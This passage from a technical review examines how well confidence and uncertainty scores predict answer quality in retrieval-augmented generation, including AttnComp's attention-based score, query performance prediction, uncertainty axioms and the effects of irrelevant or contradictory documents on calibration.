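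Stated confidence is connected to the model's internal state, but it is not a direct readout of token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38% at one of the later layers. Average log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Liu and colleagues found that confidence stated after answering did worse than logit-lens features for all six models on TriviaQA, though by only 0.007 for Llama 3 8B.

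### Cost and access

The table lists what each signal requires beyond writing the answer.

| Signal | Extra cost | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability, perplexity | Almost none | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Entropy | Almost none | Probabilities of all tokens, or the most likely ones for an approximation |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and comparisons between them | Text; token probabilities for the weighted version |
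| Attention classifier | Labelled answers; storage of attention weights | Attention weights |
| Hidden-state classifier | Labelled answers; sometimes a second run | Hidden states |
| Context and stored-knowledge scores | Conversions at many layers; labelled answers if a classifier combines them | Attention weights and hidden states |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens or a second prompt | Text |

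Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can use all of these signals. With a commercial model, they depend on what the provider's interface returns. Kumaran and colleagues report that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, so operators of those models are left with stated confidence and the version of semantic entropy that counts answers. Exceptions have included GPT-3.5, whose token probabilities researchers used in the rank-calibration tests. Attention weights and hidden states are normally available only for open-weight models.

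Trained classifiers also make it harder for an operator to switch models. Huang and colleagues note that moving their method to another language model may require redesigning and retraining it. Labeling can cost more, since experts may have to review new answers whenever the model or the documents change.

Tan and colleagues avoided the access problem by running a closed model's answers through a small open one. The resulting score describes how the small model processes the answer and its sources. It can help detect unsupported sentences, but it doesn't directly measure how uncertain the closed model was when it wrote them.

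## Attention on the instruction as a confidence score

*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) presents a system designed mainly to shorten prompts by removing irrelevant documents before a language model answers. (Zhao et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Attention to Effectively Compress Prompts for Long-Context LLMs*, use the same name for an unrelated method.) The system also produces a confidence score from a single input, the share of attention from the question to the instruction at the start of the prompt. The attention classifiers of Geissler and colleagues, by comparison, had at least 1,024 inputs. If most of the attention goes to the instruction, the documents are probably irrelevant and the answer deserves less trust.

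In a test on HotpotQA, average F1 was 0.13 for the answers with the lowest scores and 0.91 for those with the highest, but the correlation between score and F1 was only 0.35. The score depends on the documents and the question, and the system computes it before generating an answer.

### Where attention goes when documents are irrelevant

Because attention weights add up to 1, attention has to go somewhere even if nothing in the prompt is useful. Earlier research found that much of it goes to the first tokens of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. Luo and colleagues tested whether the first token gets more attention when the documents are irrelevant. They paired questions from HotpotQA and PopQA with four sets of 20 documents: those the retriever ranked 1–20, 41–60 and 81–100, and 20 random Wikipedia passages. They measured attention from the question to the first token in 16 heads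 in the 14th layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

In Luo and colleagues' detailed description, attention on the first token stayed about the same for the three retrieved sets and rose substantially only for the random passages, though they summarise the result as a consistent rise in attention as relevance falls. A document ranked 90th is often on the right topic but presumably much less likely to contain the answer than one of the first few. So before any training, the signal seems to detect documents on the wrong topic but not documents that merely lack the needed fact.

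Attention on the first token may also have its own function. Dassen and colleagues cite research in which the sink helps a model combine information from long prompts, and they interpret high values as greater reliance on that process. They measured attention when the model wrote a citation, while Luo and colleagues measured it from the question, so both interpretations could be right. But heavy attention on the first token does not by itself prove that the documents are useless.

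Two other observations shaped AttnComp. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some heads in the middle layers attended clearly more to sentences containing the evidence for an answer than heads in early or late layers did. Attention was also more concentrated when a question needed less evidence. In long articles, 80% of the attention went to 39 sentences when a single passage could answer the question, and to 63 when the answer required several passages.

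### Computing the score

AttnComp's prompt contains a fixed instruction, 100 retrieved documents and the question, in that order. The system runs the prompt through only the first 13 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. An extra attention layer, which starts out as a copy of 16 heads from the 14th layer, then computes how much attention each token of the question gives to each token of the instruction and documents. The share of a segment, meaning the instruction or one document, is

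s(segment) = (1/m) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from question token i to segment token j, averaged over the heads, and m is the number of question tokens. The confidence score is

confidence = 1 − s(instruction)

The extra layer divides each question token's attention among the instruction and the documents only, so the shares add up to 1. The confidence score is therefore the documents' total share.

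To choose documents, AttnComp starts with the instruction's share of attention and adds the documents' shares, largest first, until the sum reaches 0.95 or the next document has less than 0.01. Suppose the instruction gets 0.10, three documents get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08, and the other 97 split the remaining 0.02. AttnComp keeps the three documents, and the confidence score is 0.90. If the instruction gets 0.96, AttnComp keeps no documents, the model answers from memory, and the score is 0.04.

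The total doesn't show how the attention is spread across the documents. If 100 documents each got 0.009, none would reach the minimum of 0.01 and AttnComp would discard them all, yet the confidence score would be 0.90. Ji, Raju and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *LongAttnComp*, which adapts the system to much longer texts. The minimum share usually stopped the selection too early and performance fell significantly, so they replaced the minimum with a limit on the number of tokens kept.

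After the selection, a complete language model writes the answer from the remaining documents. In the main tests, this model is also Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence score does not use its token probabilities. If the model wrote two different answers from the same documents, both would have the same score, so the score cannot help to choose between them.

The score requires no extra computation in a system that already uses AttnComp to shorten prompts. With AttnComp, choosing documents took 0.91 seconds on average and writing the answer took 0.16 seconds, compared with 2.18 seconds for answering from all 100 documents. Average accuracy over five question sets was 44.2% with AttnComp and 42.3% with all the documents.

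The choice of layer mattered most before training. Untrained versions that stopped after 13 or 15 layers had accuracies of 44.2% and 40.9%, while those that stopped after 7, 23 or 31 layers scored between 12% and 27%. After training, all five versions scored between 41.8% and 44.2%.

### What the training rewards

The untrained layer still gave a lot of attention to irrelevant documents, especially when every document was irrelevant. Luo and colleagues therefore trained it, which changed only about 0.5% of the system's parameters. Training reduced the sum of two losses, or penalties for wrong attention shares. The first concerns the documents:

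L_doc = −Σ [rᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

where sᵢ is document i's share of attention, and rᵢ is 1 if the document is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The second has the same form but concerns the instruction:

L_ins = −[r ln s_ins + (1 − r) ln(1 − s_ins)]

where r is 1 only if none of the documents is relevant. For example, if the instruction gets 0.6 of the attention, L_ins is 0.51 when every document is irrelevant and 0.92 when at least one is relevant. The total loss is L_doc + 0.8 × L_ins.

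Replacing s_ins with 1 − c, where c is the confidence score, makes the goal of the training clearer:

L_ins = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

where y is 1 if at least one document is relevant. Classifiers that estimate probabilities commonly use this loss. If it were the only loss, the best possible score would be the probability that at least one of the documents is relevant. The document loss also favours high scores when there is a relevant document and low scores when there isn't, but it can distort the scale. Neither formula mentions whether an answer is correct.

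There is also no separate target for incomplete evidence. When two documents are relevant, L_doc is lowest when each gets 0.5 of the attention, so their total is the same as for a single relevant document. If the retriever finds only one of the passages that a HotpotQA question needs, the score should still be near 1 under the definition of y, even though that passage may not be enough to answer the question.

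The training data consisted of 8,000 questions from HotpotQA's training set, each with 100 documents. For 2,000 of the questions, all the documents were labelled irrelevant. Luo and colleagues produced the labels automatically:

1. The untrained system selected documents three times, with the documents in a different order each time. Only those it kept every time counted as relevant.
2. Llama 3.1 8B answered the question from these documents. If the answer was correct, the labels stood.
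3. If it was wrong, the model tried again with all 100 documents. If it now succeeded, the selection had evidently missed something, and the researchers discarded the example.
4. If it failed again, they replaced the selected documents with random ones and labelled all 100 irrelevant.

Under this procedure, the "relevant" group contains only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and the "irrelevant" group contains only questions that it got wrong even with all 100 documents. The labels therefore separate easy questions from hard ones as well as good documents from bad ones. The extra layer also processes the question, so it could have learned to recognise hard questions directly.

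### An F1 of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.35

To test the confidence score, Luo and colleagues divided HotpotQA test questions into ten groups by score and computed the average F1 of each group. The average was 0.13 for confidence scores below 0.1 and 0.91 for those above 0.9. The Pearson correlation between confidence and F1 was 0.35 for AttnComp's answers and 0.32 for answers that the same model wrote from all 100 documents.

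The rise is much too large to be chance. Even with only 30 answers in each outer group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.08, a tenth of the 0.78 difference. But the score is a weak guide to single answers. A correlation of 0.35 explains about 12% of the variance in F1, and predicting F1 from the score with a straight line would give a typical error only 6% smaller than predicting the average for every answer. If half the answers were right, and the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, this correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70.

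Luo and colleagues call the groups deciles, which would each hold a tenth of the answers, but they describe the outer groups as scores below 0.1 and above 0.9, which are fixed intervals. These descriptions can both be right only if a tenth of the scores fell below 0.1 and another tenth above 0.9. Luo and colleagues don't give the number of answers in each group in their description of the test.

A calculation not in the paper shows that the scores cannot be evenly spread if F1 rises steadily with them. Suppose ten intervals of equal width held equal numbers of answers, and average F1 rose in equal steps from 0.13 to 0.91. The ten averages would have a standard deviation of 0.249. The overall average F1 would be 0.52, and since F1 lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of F1 across individual answers could be at most √(0.52 × 0.48), or 0.50. The correlation would then be at least about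 0.249 / 0.50, or 0.50, by the same reasoning as for the correlation ratio.

The reported correlation is well below that, so either the confidence scores are clustered close together or F1 rises unevenly as they increase. AttnComp's actual average F1 on HotpotQA was 0.483. Two simple patterns would fit both this average and a correlation of about 0.35.

| | Bunched scores | Uneven rise |
|---|---|---|
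| Distribution of scores | Bell-shaped around 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.20 | A tenth of the answers in each interval |
| Average F1, lowest to highest interval | Equal steps from 0.13 to 0.91 | 0.13, then a slow rise from 0.35 to 0.60, then 0.91 |
| Answers with a score below 0.1 | About 4% | 10% |
| Answers with a score above 0.9 | About 1% | 10% |

The difference matters to an operator who wants to show only answers with an expected F1 of 0.9. About one answer in a hundred would qualify under the first pattern, and one in ten under the second. The real pattern may be a mixture of the two. The training was meant to push the scores close to 0 or 1, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them ended up there. If every answer fell into one of the two outer groups, the correlation would be at least 0.78.

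At both ends of the scale, the score is close to average F1, so it looks almost calibrated. This may not hold for other questions. AttnComp's average F1 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several passages, was only 0.214. The score would also have to be much lower there to be calibrated, but the paper doesn't report confidence scores for that set.

### Good documents or easy questions

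Luo and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of retrieval quality. They argue that when the documents are poor, the model relies more on what it learned in training, and its answers become less reliable. The score's correlation of 0.32 with the F1 of answers from all 100 documents partly supports this. The score predicted F1 almost as well for these answers, which were produced without AttnComp's selection, as for those produced with it, so it must reflect something the two pipelines have in common.

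The two pipelines share the retrieved documents, the question and the answering model. Many answers will be right in both or wrong in both, so a score that only tracked question difficulty could predict correctness in both about equally well. The training labels give a specific reason to suspect this.

The lowest-scored answers add to the suspicion, because their questions seem to be unusually hard even for a model that answers from memory. AttnComp keeps no documents if the score is 0.05 or lower, and few if it is between 0.05 and 0.1. The average F1 in the lowest group was 0.13, about half the 0.265 that Llama 3.1 8B averaged on all of HotpotQA without any documents. Misleading documents could have caused some of the errors, however.

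To test whether the score measures retrieval quality or question difficulty, researchers could run the same question with good documents and with bad ones. If the score measures retrieval quality, it should fall with the bad documents. Researchers could also correlate the score with the F1 of closed-book answers, which do not depend on the documents. A strong correlation would mean that the score largely reflects how hard the question is. The test with random passages varied the documents, but it used the untrained model and did not measure answer quality.

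Even a perfect measure of retrieval quality would miss some errors. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out what the model already knows and how it uses the documents. A model that knows the answer can answer correctly even when the documents are irrelevant and the score is low. A model can also misread a good passage, as GPT-3.5 did with the speed of dragonflies, and give a wrong answer with a high score.

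The evidence is also narrow. Luo and colleagues tested document selection on five question sets but tested the confidence score only on HotpotQA, which also supplied the training questions. They did not compare the score with token probabilities or any other confidence signal, and they used no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues note that the trained system was never released, so outside researchers cannot simply rerun the test on other questions.

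Ji and colleagues built their own version with the same two losses and found that its performance depended heavily on the training questions. After they trained it on SQuAD and HotpotQA, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 41.7% of the questions in LongBench v2, a test with long documents, from the shortened texts, compared with 51.1% from the first and last parts of the full texts, up to 100,000 tokens. Further training that included two other sets of multi-step questions raised the result to between 48.9% and 49.7%. They did not test the confidence score, but it comes from the same attention layer, so it may also work less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

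### Predicting how well a search went

Search engineers worked on a similar problem long before RAG. Query performance prediction estimates how good a set of search results is without human judgements of relevance. Some methods use only the query, for example by checking how rare its words are. Others examine the results:

- The simplest method takes the retriever's score for the top document, although Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, found it close to useless on questions that need logical reasoning.
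- NQC measures how much the retriever's scores vary among the top documents. A large spread suggests that some documents stand out from the rest.
- A-Pair-Ratio compares how similar the first few documents are to each other with how similar documents further down the list are to each other.
- Dense-QPP measures how tightly the vectors of the query and the top documents cluster together.

Most of these predictors need only the retriever's scores or vectors. AttnComp's score has a similar purpose, but it comes from a language model that processes all the documents together with the question.

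*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang et al., 2025) tested whether such predictions also indicate the quality of the final answer. It used two agentic RAG systems, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, in which a language model decides when to search and writes its own queries. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the Spearman correlation between the prediction for the first search and the F1 of the final answer ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. Correlations can exceed 0.5 in ordinary search, where the predictions are about the quality of the search results themselves.

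The correlations were highest for Search-R1 with the dense retriever E5, at 0.19 to 0.25 across the four predictors. For R1-Searcher with the same retriever, they were only 0.03 to 0.09. Tian and colleagues describe all the correlations as significant, but the lowest could be due to chance, since the standard error with 3,610 questions is about 0.017.

In five of the six combinations of system and retriever, the number of searches correlated more strongly with answer quality than any of the predictors did. Answers tended to be worse when a system had searched more often, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.32. However, the count is not available until the system has finished searching.

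AttnComp's correlation of 0.35 is higher than all of these, but the results are only roughly comparable. One study used Pearson correlation on HotpotQA and the other used Spearman correlation on Natural Questions. The agentic systems also made about two searches per question on average, and the predictors used the results of only the first. AttnComp scored the same documents that the model could use for its answer.

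A later study of ordinary RAG, *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026), includes the comparison with token probabilities that AttnComp lacks. The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer the same 3,610 questions from the top two documents, and they combined the predictors using weights fitted on separate questions. The table shows the Spearman correlations with F1 for three retrievers, the second of which re-ranks BM25's results with a language model called MonoT5.

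| Signal | BM25 | BM25 and MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single retrieval predictor | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Five retrieval predictors combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Length-normalised token probability | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval predictors and token probability | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| All signals, including text quality | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The retrieval predictors and the token probability of the answer did about equally well, and combining them was clearly better than using either alone, so each must contain information that the other lacks. AttnComp's score might likewise add information to token probabilities, since it comes from the documents and question alone. Its correlation of 0.35 is not much higher than the 0.26 to 0.30 reached by a score that takes almost no computation, though that score was tested on a different question set.

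Single retrieval predictors were less dependable. Dense-QPP was best with the first two retrievers, and A-Pair-Ratio was best with E5. With MonoT5, NQC had a correlation of −0.13, so answers tended to be slightly worse when predicted quality was higher.

Tian and colleagues also tried to predict how much the documents improved an answer, measured as its F1 minus the F1 of a closed-book answer to the same question. This was harder, partly because even excellent documents add little if the model already knows the answer. Correlations with the improvement were 0.20 to 0.22 for the combined retrieval predictors, 0.14 to 0.15 for token probability, and 0.26 for the best combination. The same test on AttnComp would show whether its score predicts the benefit of the documents or mainly the difficulty of the question.

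The number of documents may favour AttnComp. When Tian and colleagues raised the number from two to ten with E5, the retrieval predictors became less accurate, while token probability became more accurate and accounted for most of what the combination could predict. AttnComp's correlation of 0.35 came from a test with 100 documents, where the simpler retrieval predictors could be much weaker, so token probability would be a harder baseline to beat.

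## How retrieved text changes what a score measures

A token's probability depends on the whole prompt, so adding documents can change an answer's confidence score even if the answer stays the same. That change is useful when the documents contain good evidence. But a model can also become more confident when given irrelevant or wrong documents, and it can answer confidently from memory when the documents lack the needed fact.

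### Five axioms and two assumptions

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) proposed five axioms for how documents should affect a model's uncertainty. Each axiom compares the model's uncertainty about its answer to a question without documents and its uncertainty about its answer with them. The first four rows of the table use their example, the name of Manchester United's stadium, with a document that names Old Trafford.

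| Answer without documents | Answer with documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Support the answer | Fall |
| Wembley | Wembley | Contradict the answer | Rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Contradict the old answer, support the new one | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Support the old answer, contradict the new one | Rise |
| Any answer | The same answer | Neither, because they are irrelevant | Stay about the same |

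The two axioms about changed answers follow from the premise that a wrong answer always has higher uncertainty than a right one. The other three rest on intuition. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that the list has gaps. For example, it includes no rule for cases where the model changes its answer and the documents contradict both the old answer and the new one.

The axioms also assume that the documents are correct and do not contradict each other. If the documents are wrong, the axioms can require uncertainty to change in the wrong direction. Suppose a web page states that Manchester United play at Wembley, and a model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. The page contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, so the axioms require uncertainty to fall, even though the model has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

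### Lower uncertainty with almost any document

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The simplest measure was predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of ten sampled answers. Llama 2's predictive entropy on PopQA averaged 1.29 without documents, 1.11 with irrelevant documents, 0.54 with documents retrieved by BM25 and 0.34 with the right document.

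More relevant documents lowered uncertainty further, as they should. But irrelevant documents also lowered it, without making the answers more accurate. The effect was stronger in Mistral. One measure of disagreement among its sampled answers fell from 0.48 to 0.05 with irrelevant documents, almost as far as with the right document (0.03). Repeated refusals could explain this drop, because ten identical refusals count as perfect agreement.

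The next table shows Llama 2's results on PopQA with documents from the dense retriever Contriever. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, is on a different scale here than in the version described earlier.

| Answer without and with documents | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 3.79 → 3.16 |
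| Same wrong answer | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Wrong, then right | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Right, then wrong | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 4.19 → 3.41 |

Uncertainty fell in all four cases, including the two in which it should have risen, although in those two the falls in predictive entropy were not statistically significant. After retrieval, wrong answers still had higher average uncertainty than right ones, so the measures still had some use. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 on these answers. The larger problem arises when a system compares scores from answers with and without documents, or applies the same threshold to both, because the documents lower uncertainty whether or not the answer is right.

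One weakness of the test is that it sorted answers into the four cases by comparing them with the reference answer, without checking what the documents contained. If Contriever returned a misleading passage that supported a wrong answer, lower uncertainty would be a reasonable response to the passage. Soudani and colleagues got similar results in a version where a classifier compared the answers with the documents, but that classifier counted any document that didn't contradict an answer as supporting it.

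### Why irrelevant documents can seem to raise uncertainty

The axiom on irrelevant documents applies only to questions where the model keeps its answer. For those questions in PopQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, even though the average over all questions fell from 1.29 to 1.11.

Both results can be true because the groups differ. Answers that stay the same when an irrelevant document is added tend to be ones the model was already fairly sure of, so their average starts at 0.897 rather than 1.29. If the model kept 30% of its answers, the average for the other 70% must have fallen from about 1.46 to 1.20. The overall fall therefore comes from questions on which the model changed its answer, which the axiom doesn't cover.

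Predictive entropy for unchanged answers rose by 0.012 on PopQA, from 0.87 to 1.16 on TriviaQA, and from 2.07 to 2.25 on Natural Questions. Soudani and colleagues count any statistically significant change as a violation, so even the PopQA rise counts against the measure, though a change that small would make no difference to an operator.

### A correction based on support

Soudani and colleagues used the axioms to design a correction, which multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on the documents:

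corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × uncertainty

E measures how similar the closed-book answer and the new answer are in meaning. R₁ measures how well the documents support the closed-book answer, and R₂ measures how well they support the new one. All three lie between 0 and 1. The best version used MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a text, to compute R₁ and R₂, and set k₁ and k₂ to 0.05, k₃ to 0.90 and k₄ to 1.20. With these values, an answer's uncertainty is multiplied by 0.20 if the answer is unchanged and the documents fully support it, and by 1.20 if the answer has changed and the documents support neither version.

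With Llama 2 and documents retrieved by Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. The AUROC of predictive entropy rose less, by between 0.03 and 0.05.

The correction puts most of its weight on support for the new answer, so it effectively combines an uncertainty score with a faithfulness check. The comparison did not include MiniCheck alone, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty score still contributes. The correction also requires a closed-book answer to every question.

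The corrected scores also did not follow every axiom more often. When the model repeated a wrong answer, uncorrected semantic entropy rose in 33.8% of cases on Natural Questions and 31.5% on PopQA. After correction, it rose in 32.5% and 31.5%. This is likely because some retrieved passages supported the wrong answer, so MiniCheck's score lowered that answer's uncertainty.

### Larger models and refusals

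Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are old and small, and a study of larger models suggests that some of these results may not apply to them. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next 80B with three kinds of documents. Relevant documents contained all or part of the answer, distracting ones were on a similar topic but did not help, and random ones came from searches for other questions.

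Relevant documents made the models' answers more probable on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. This agrees with the axiom on supported answers. However, the answers did not become more probable on Natural Questions, and mostly did not on PopQA, where the right document had cut Llama 2's predictive entropy by about three-quarters.

Random documents mainly caused refusals. The table shows how Gemma 3 27B responded to TriviaQA questions that it had answered correctly without documents.

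| Document | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The axiom on irrelevant documents would apply to very few of these questions, because the model almost never kept its answer. The refusals come largely from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The version of the model without this tuning answered 89.4% of the questions correctly with a random document in the prompt.

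Yeh and Li also found that random documents shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt far from its closed-book position, and that models refused more often when the shift was large. If a test with poor retrieval counts refusals as wrong answers, a hidden-state classifier could do well by predicting refusals. Recognising a refusal is much easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one, because a refusal is visible in the text.

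### When the document is wrong

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested what happens when documents are not trustworthy. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered "Yes" or "No". The confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" added up to 1. The table shows averages over the six models.

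| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

The correct page improved accuracy, calibration and discrimination. With only the incorrect page, more than half the answers were wrong, and confidence scores identified them no better than chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.456, so if the scores were too high across the whole scale, average confidence was about 0.88. These results are what one would expect if confidence reflects how clearly the prompt favours one answer, since a persuasive wrong page can favour an answer as clearly as a correct page.

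The newest model in the test, Qwen3.5 9B, was well calibrated in the other four conditions, with an ECE between 0.021 and 0.059. With only the incorrect page, its ECE was 0.435, close to the average.

When both pages were in the prompt, reversing their order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. The conflict had little effect on the scores. Adding the incorrect page after the correct one lowered average confidence by 0.048, while accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. Adding it before the correct page lowered confidence by 0.060 and accuracy by 20 points. The models could not refuse or point out the contradiction, which some might have done in a normal conversation.

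### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

An earlier medical study shows confidence rising without any change in accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato et al., 2024) tested nine models on 2,206 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The prompt contained an explanation of the right answer, three explanations that belonged to other questions, or no documents. The study measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, and calibration with a version of ECE that uses equal-count bins.

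Without documents, the small model Phi-3.5 answered 51.5% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 5.6 percentage points. With three irrelevant explanations before the question, its accuracy was 51.8%, but its calibration error was 33.7 points. The average probability it assigned to its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Ozaki and colleagues list Phi-3.5 among the models that can identify useful documents, since it was more confident with the right explanation than with irrelevant ones. But even irrelevant explanations made it much more confident than it was without documents.

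Other models behaved differently. Irrelevant explanations in the same position barely changed the calibration error of Qwen2.5 14B, which was 11.9 points compared with 12.1. The right explanation raised the error of Llama 2 70B from 2.2 to 22.4 points because the model became underconfident. Its accuracy rose to 72.6%, but the average probability of its right answers was only 0.54.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of helpful and irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages came from searches for the question, so they resembled it without containing the answer. A Llama model answered English questions and a Qwen model answered Chinese ones. Each model had roughly 7 billion parameters and answered every question 16 times. The confidence score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The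 table shows Brier scores (lower is better).

| Passages in the prompt | English, Llama | Chinese, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 1 helpful, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One helpful passage made a large difference, but increasing the number of irrelevant passages from nine to 19 made almost none. Part of the improvement came from higher accuracy. In a related test, Qwen answered 41% of questions correctly without passages and 86% with one helpful passage among ten. If every answer in each condition had received a confidence score equal to that condition's accuracy, the Brier scores would have been 0.24 and 0.12. A large part of the fall in Brier score from 0.250 to 0.078 therefore did not require better judgement of individual answers.

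The Brier scores also leave out refusals, so the figures for irrelevant passages cover only the questions that the model attempted. With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen refused 35.5% of the questions that it could answer from memory. It refused none of them with no passages or one helpful passage. The effect of irrelevant passages also depends on which confidence score is used. With one of the prompts that asked Llama to state its confidence, the Brier score improved from 0.445 without passages to 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones, the opposite of the result for agreement among samples.

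Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, ECE averaged over four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and retriever. To find the cause, they gave models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two extra passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra passages were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory.

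Contradictory passages made confidence scores the least reliable. On two question sets, they raised average ECE by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 35.1% for a DeepSeek model of the same size, while average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant and related passages increased average confidence, although they added no evidence. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC almost as much as contradictory ones (8.6% versus 9.1% for Llama, and 15.7% versus 16.1% for DeepSeek). The paper uses percentages both for relative changes and for differences in points, so the exact size of these effects is unclear.

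Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples that followed three rules. A model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge if the passages conflict, and do the same if none of them helps. Across the four models, the training lowered average ECE from 0.405 to 0.296 on prompts with similar artificial noise, and from 0.49 to 0.30 on passages from a real retriever.

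Soudani and colleagues assume that documents are correct, so under their axiom a contradiction should make the model less certain of its answer. Liu and colleagues do not assume this, so under their rule for conflicting passages, confidence should return to its closed-book level. The axiom suits a company that answers from its own checked documents, while the rule is safer for a system that searches the open web.

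The studies by Han, Zhou and Liu all found that bad evidence lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. Only Han's and Liu's tested passages that contradict each other, and both found that including a passage with the right answer does not guarantee good calibration in that case. Zhou's study found less harm than Liu's from irrelevant passages next to a helpful one, but it never tested the helpful passage alone. The results may differ because the first few irrelevant passages cause most of the harm, or because stated confidence is more easily affected than agreement among samples.

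When extra noise lowers accuracy, certainty sometimes falls too, as it should, so noise does not always cause overconfidence. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG, added ten randomly chosen documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. On two of three question sets, both accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most systems. On the third, which the model already handled well without retrieval, the extra documents had little effect.

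### Retrieval depth and the reversal of perplexity

The studies so far measured whether answers were correct. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) asked whether perplexity can detect unfaithful answers. They tested four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SQuAD.

In the main test, the researchers took answers written with retrieved passages and had the model insert one unsupported change into each, such as a different date, a plausible extra detail, or a false connection between two facts from the passages. A judge model confirmed that the passages did not support the altered answers. The researchers then matched faithful and altered answers by word count so that length would not reveal which were altered. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91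 across the eight combinations of model and question set.

The design probably makes detection easier than in practice. A model normally assigns a high probability to an answer it has just written, and an inserted change moves the text away from what the model would have written. The model may also assign a high probability to errors it makes unprompted.

Ansari and Agrahari therefore also tested unaltered answers and varied the number of passages. The table shows the two combinations for which perplexity failed most clearly with one passage. Each row covers 100 answers.

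| Model and questions | Passages | Unsupported answers | AUROC of perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 | 0.74 to 0.91 |

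With one retrieved passage, unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. Low perplexity was therefore worse than guessing as a way to identify supported answers.

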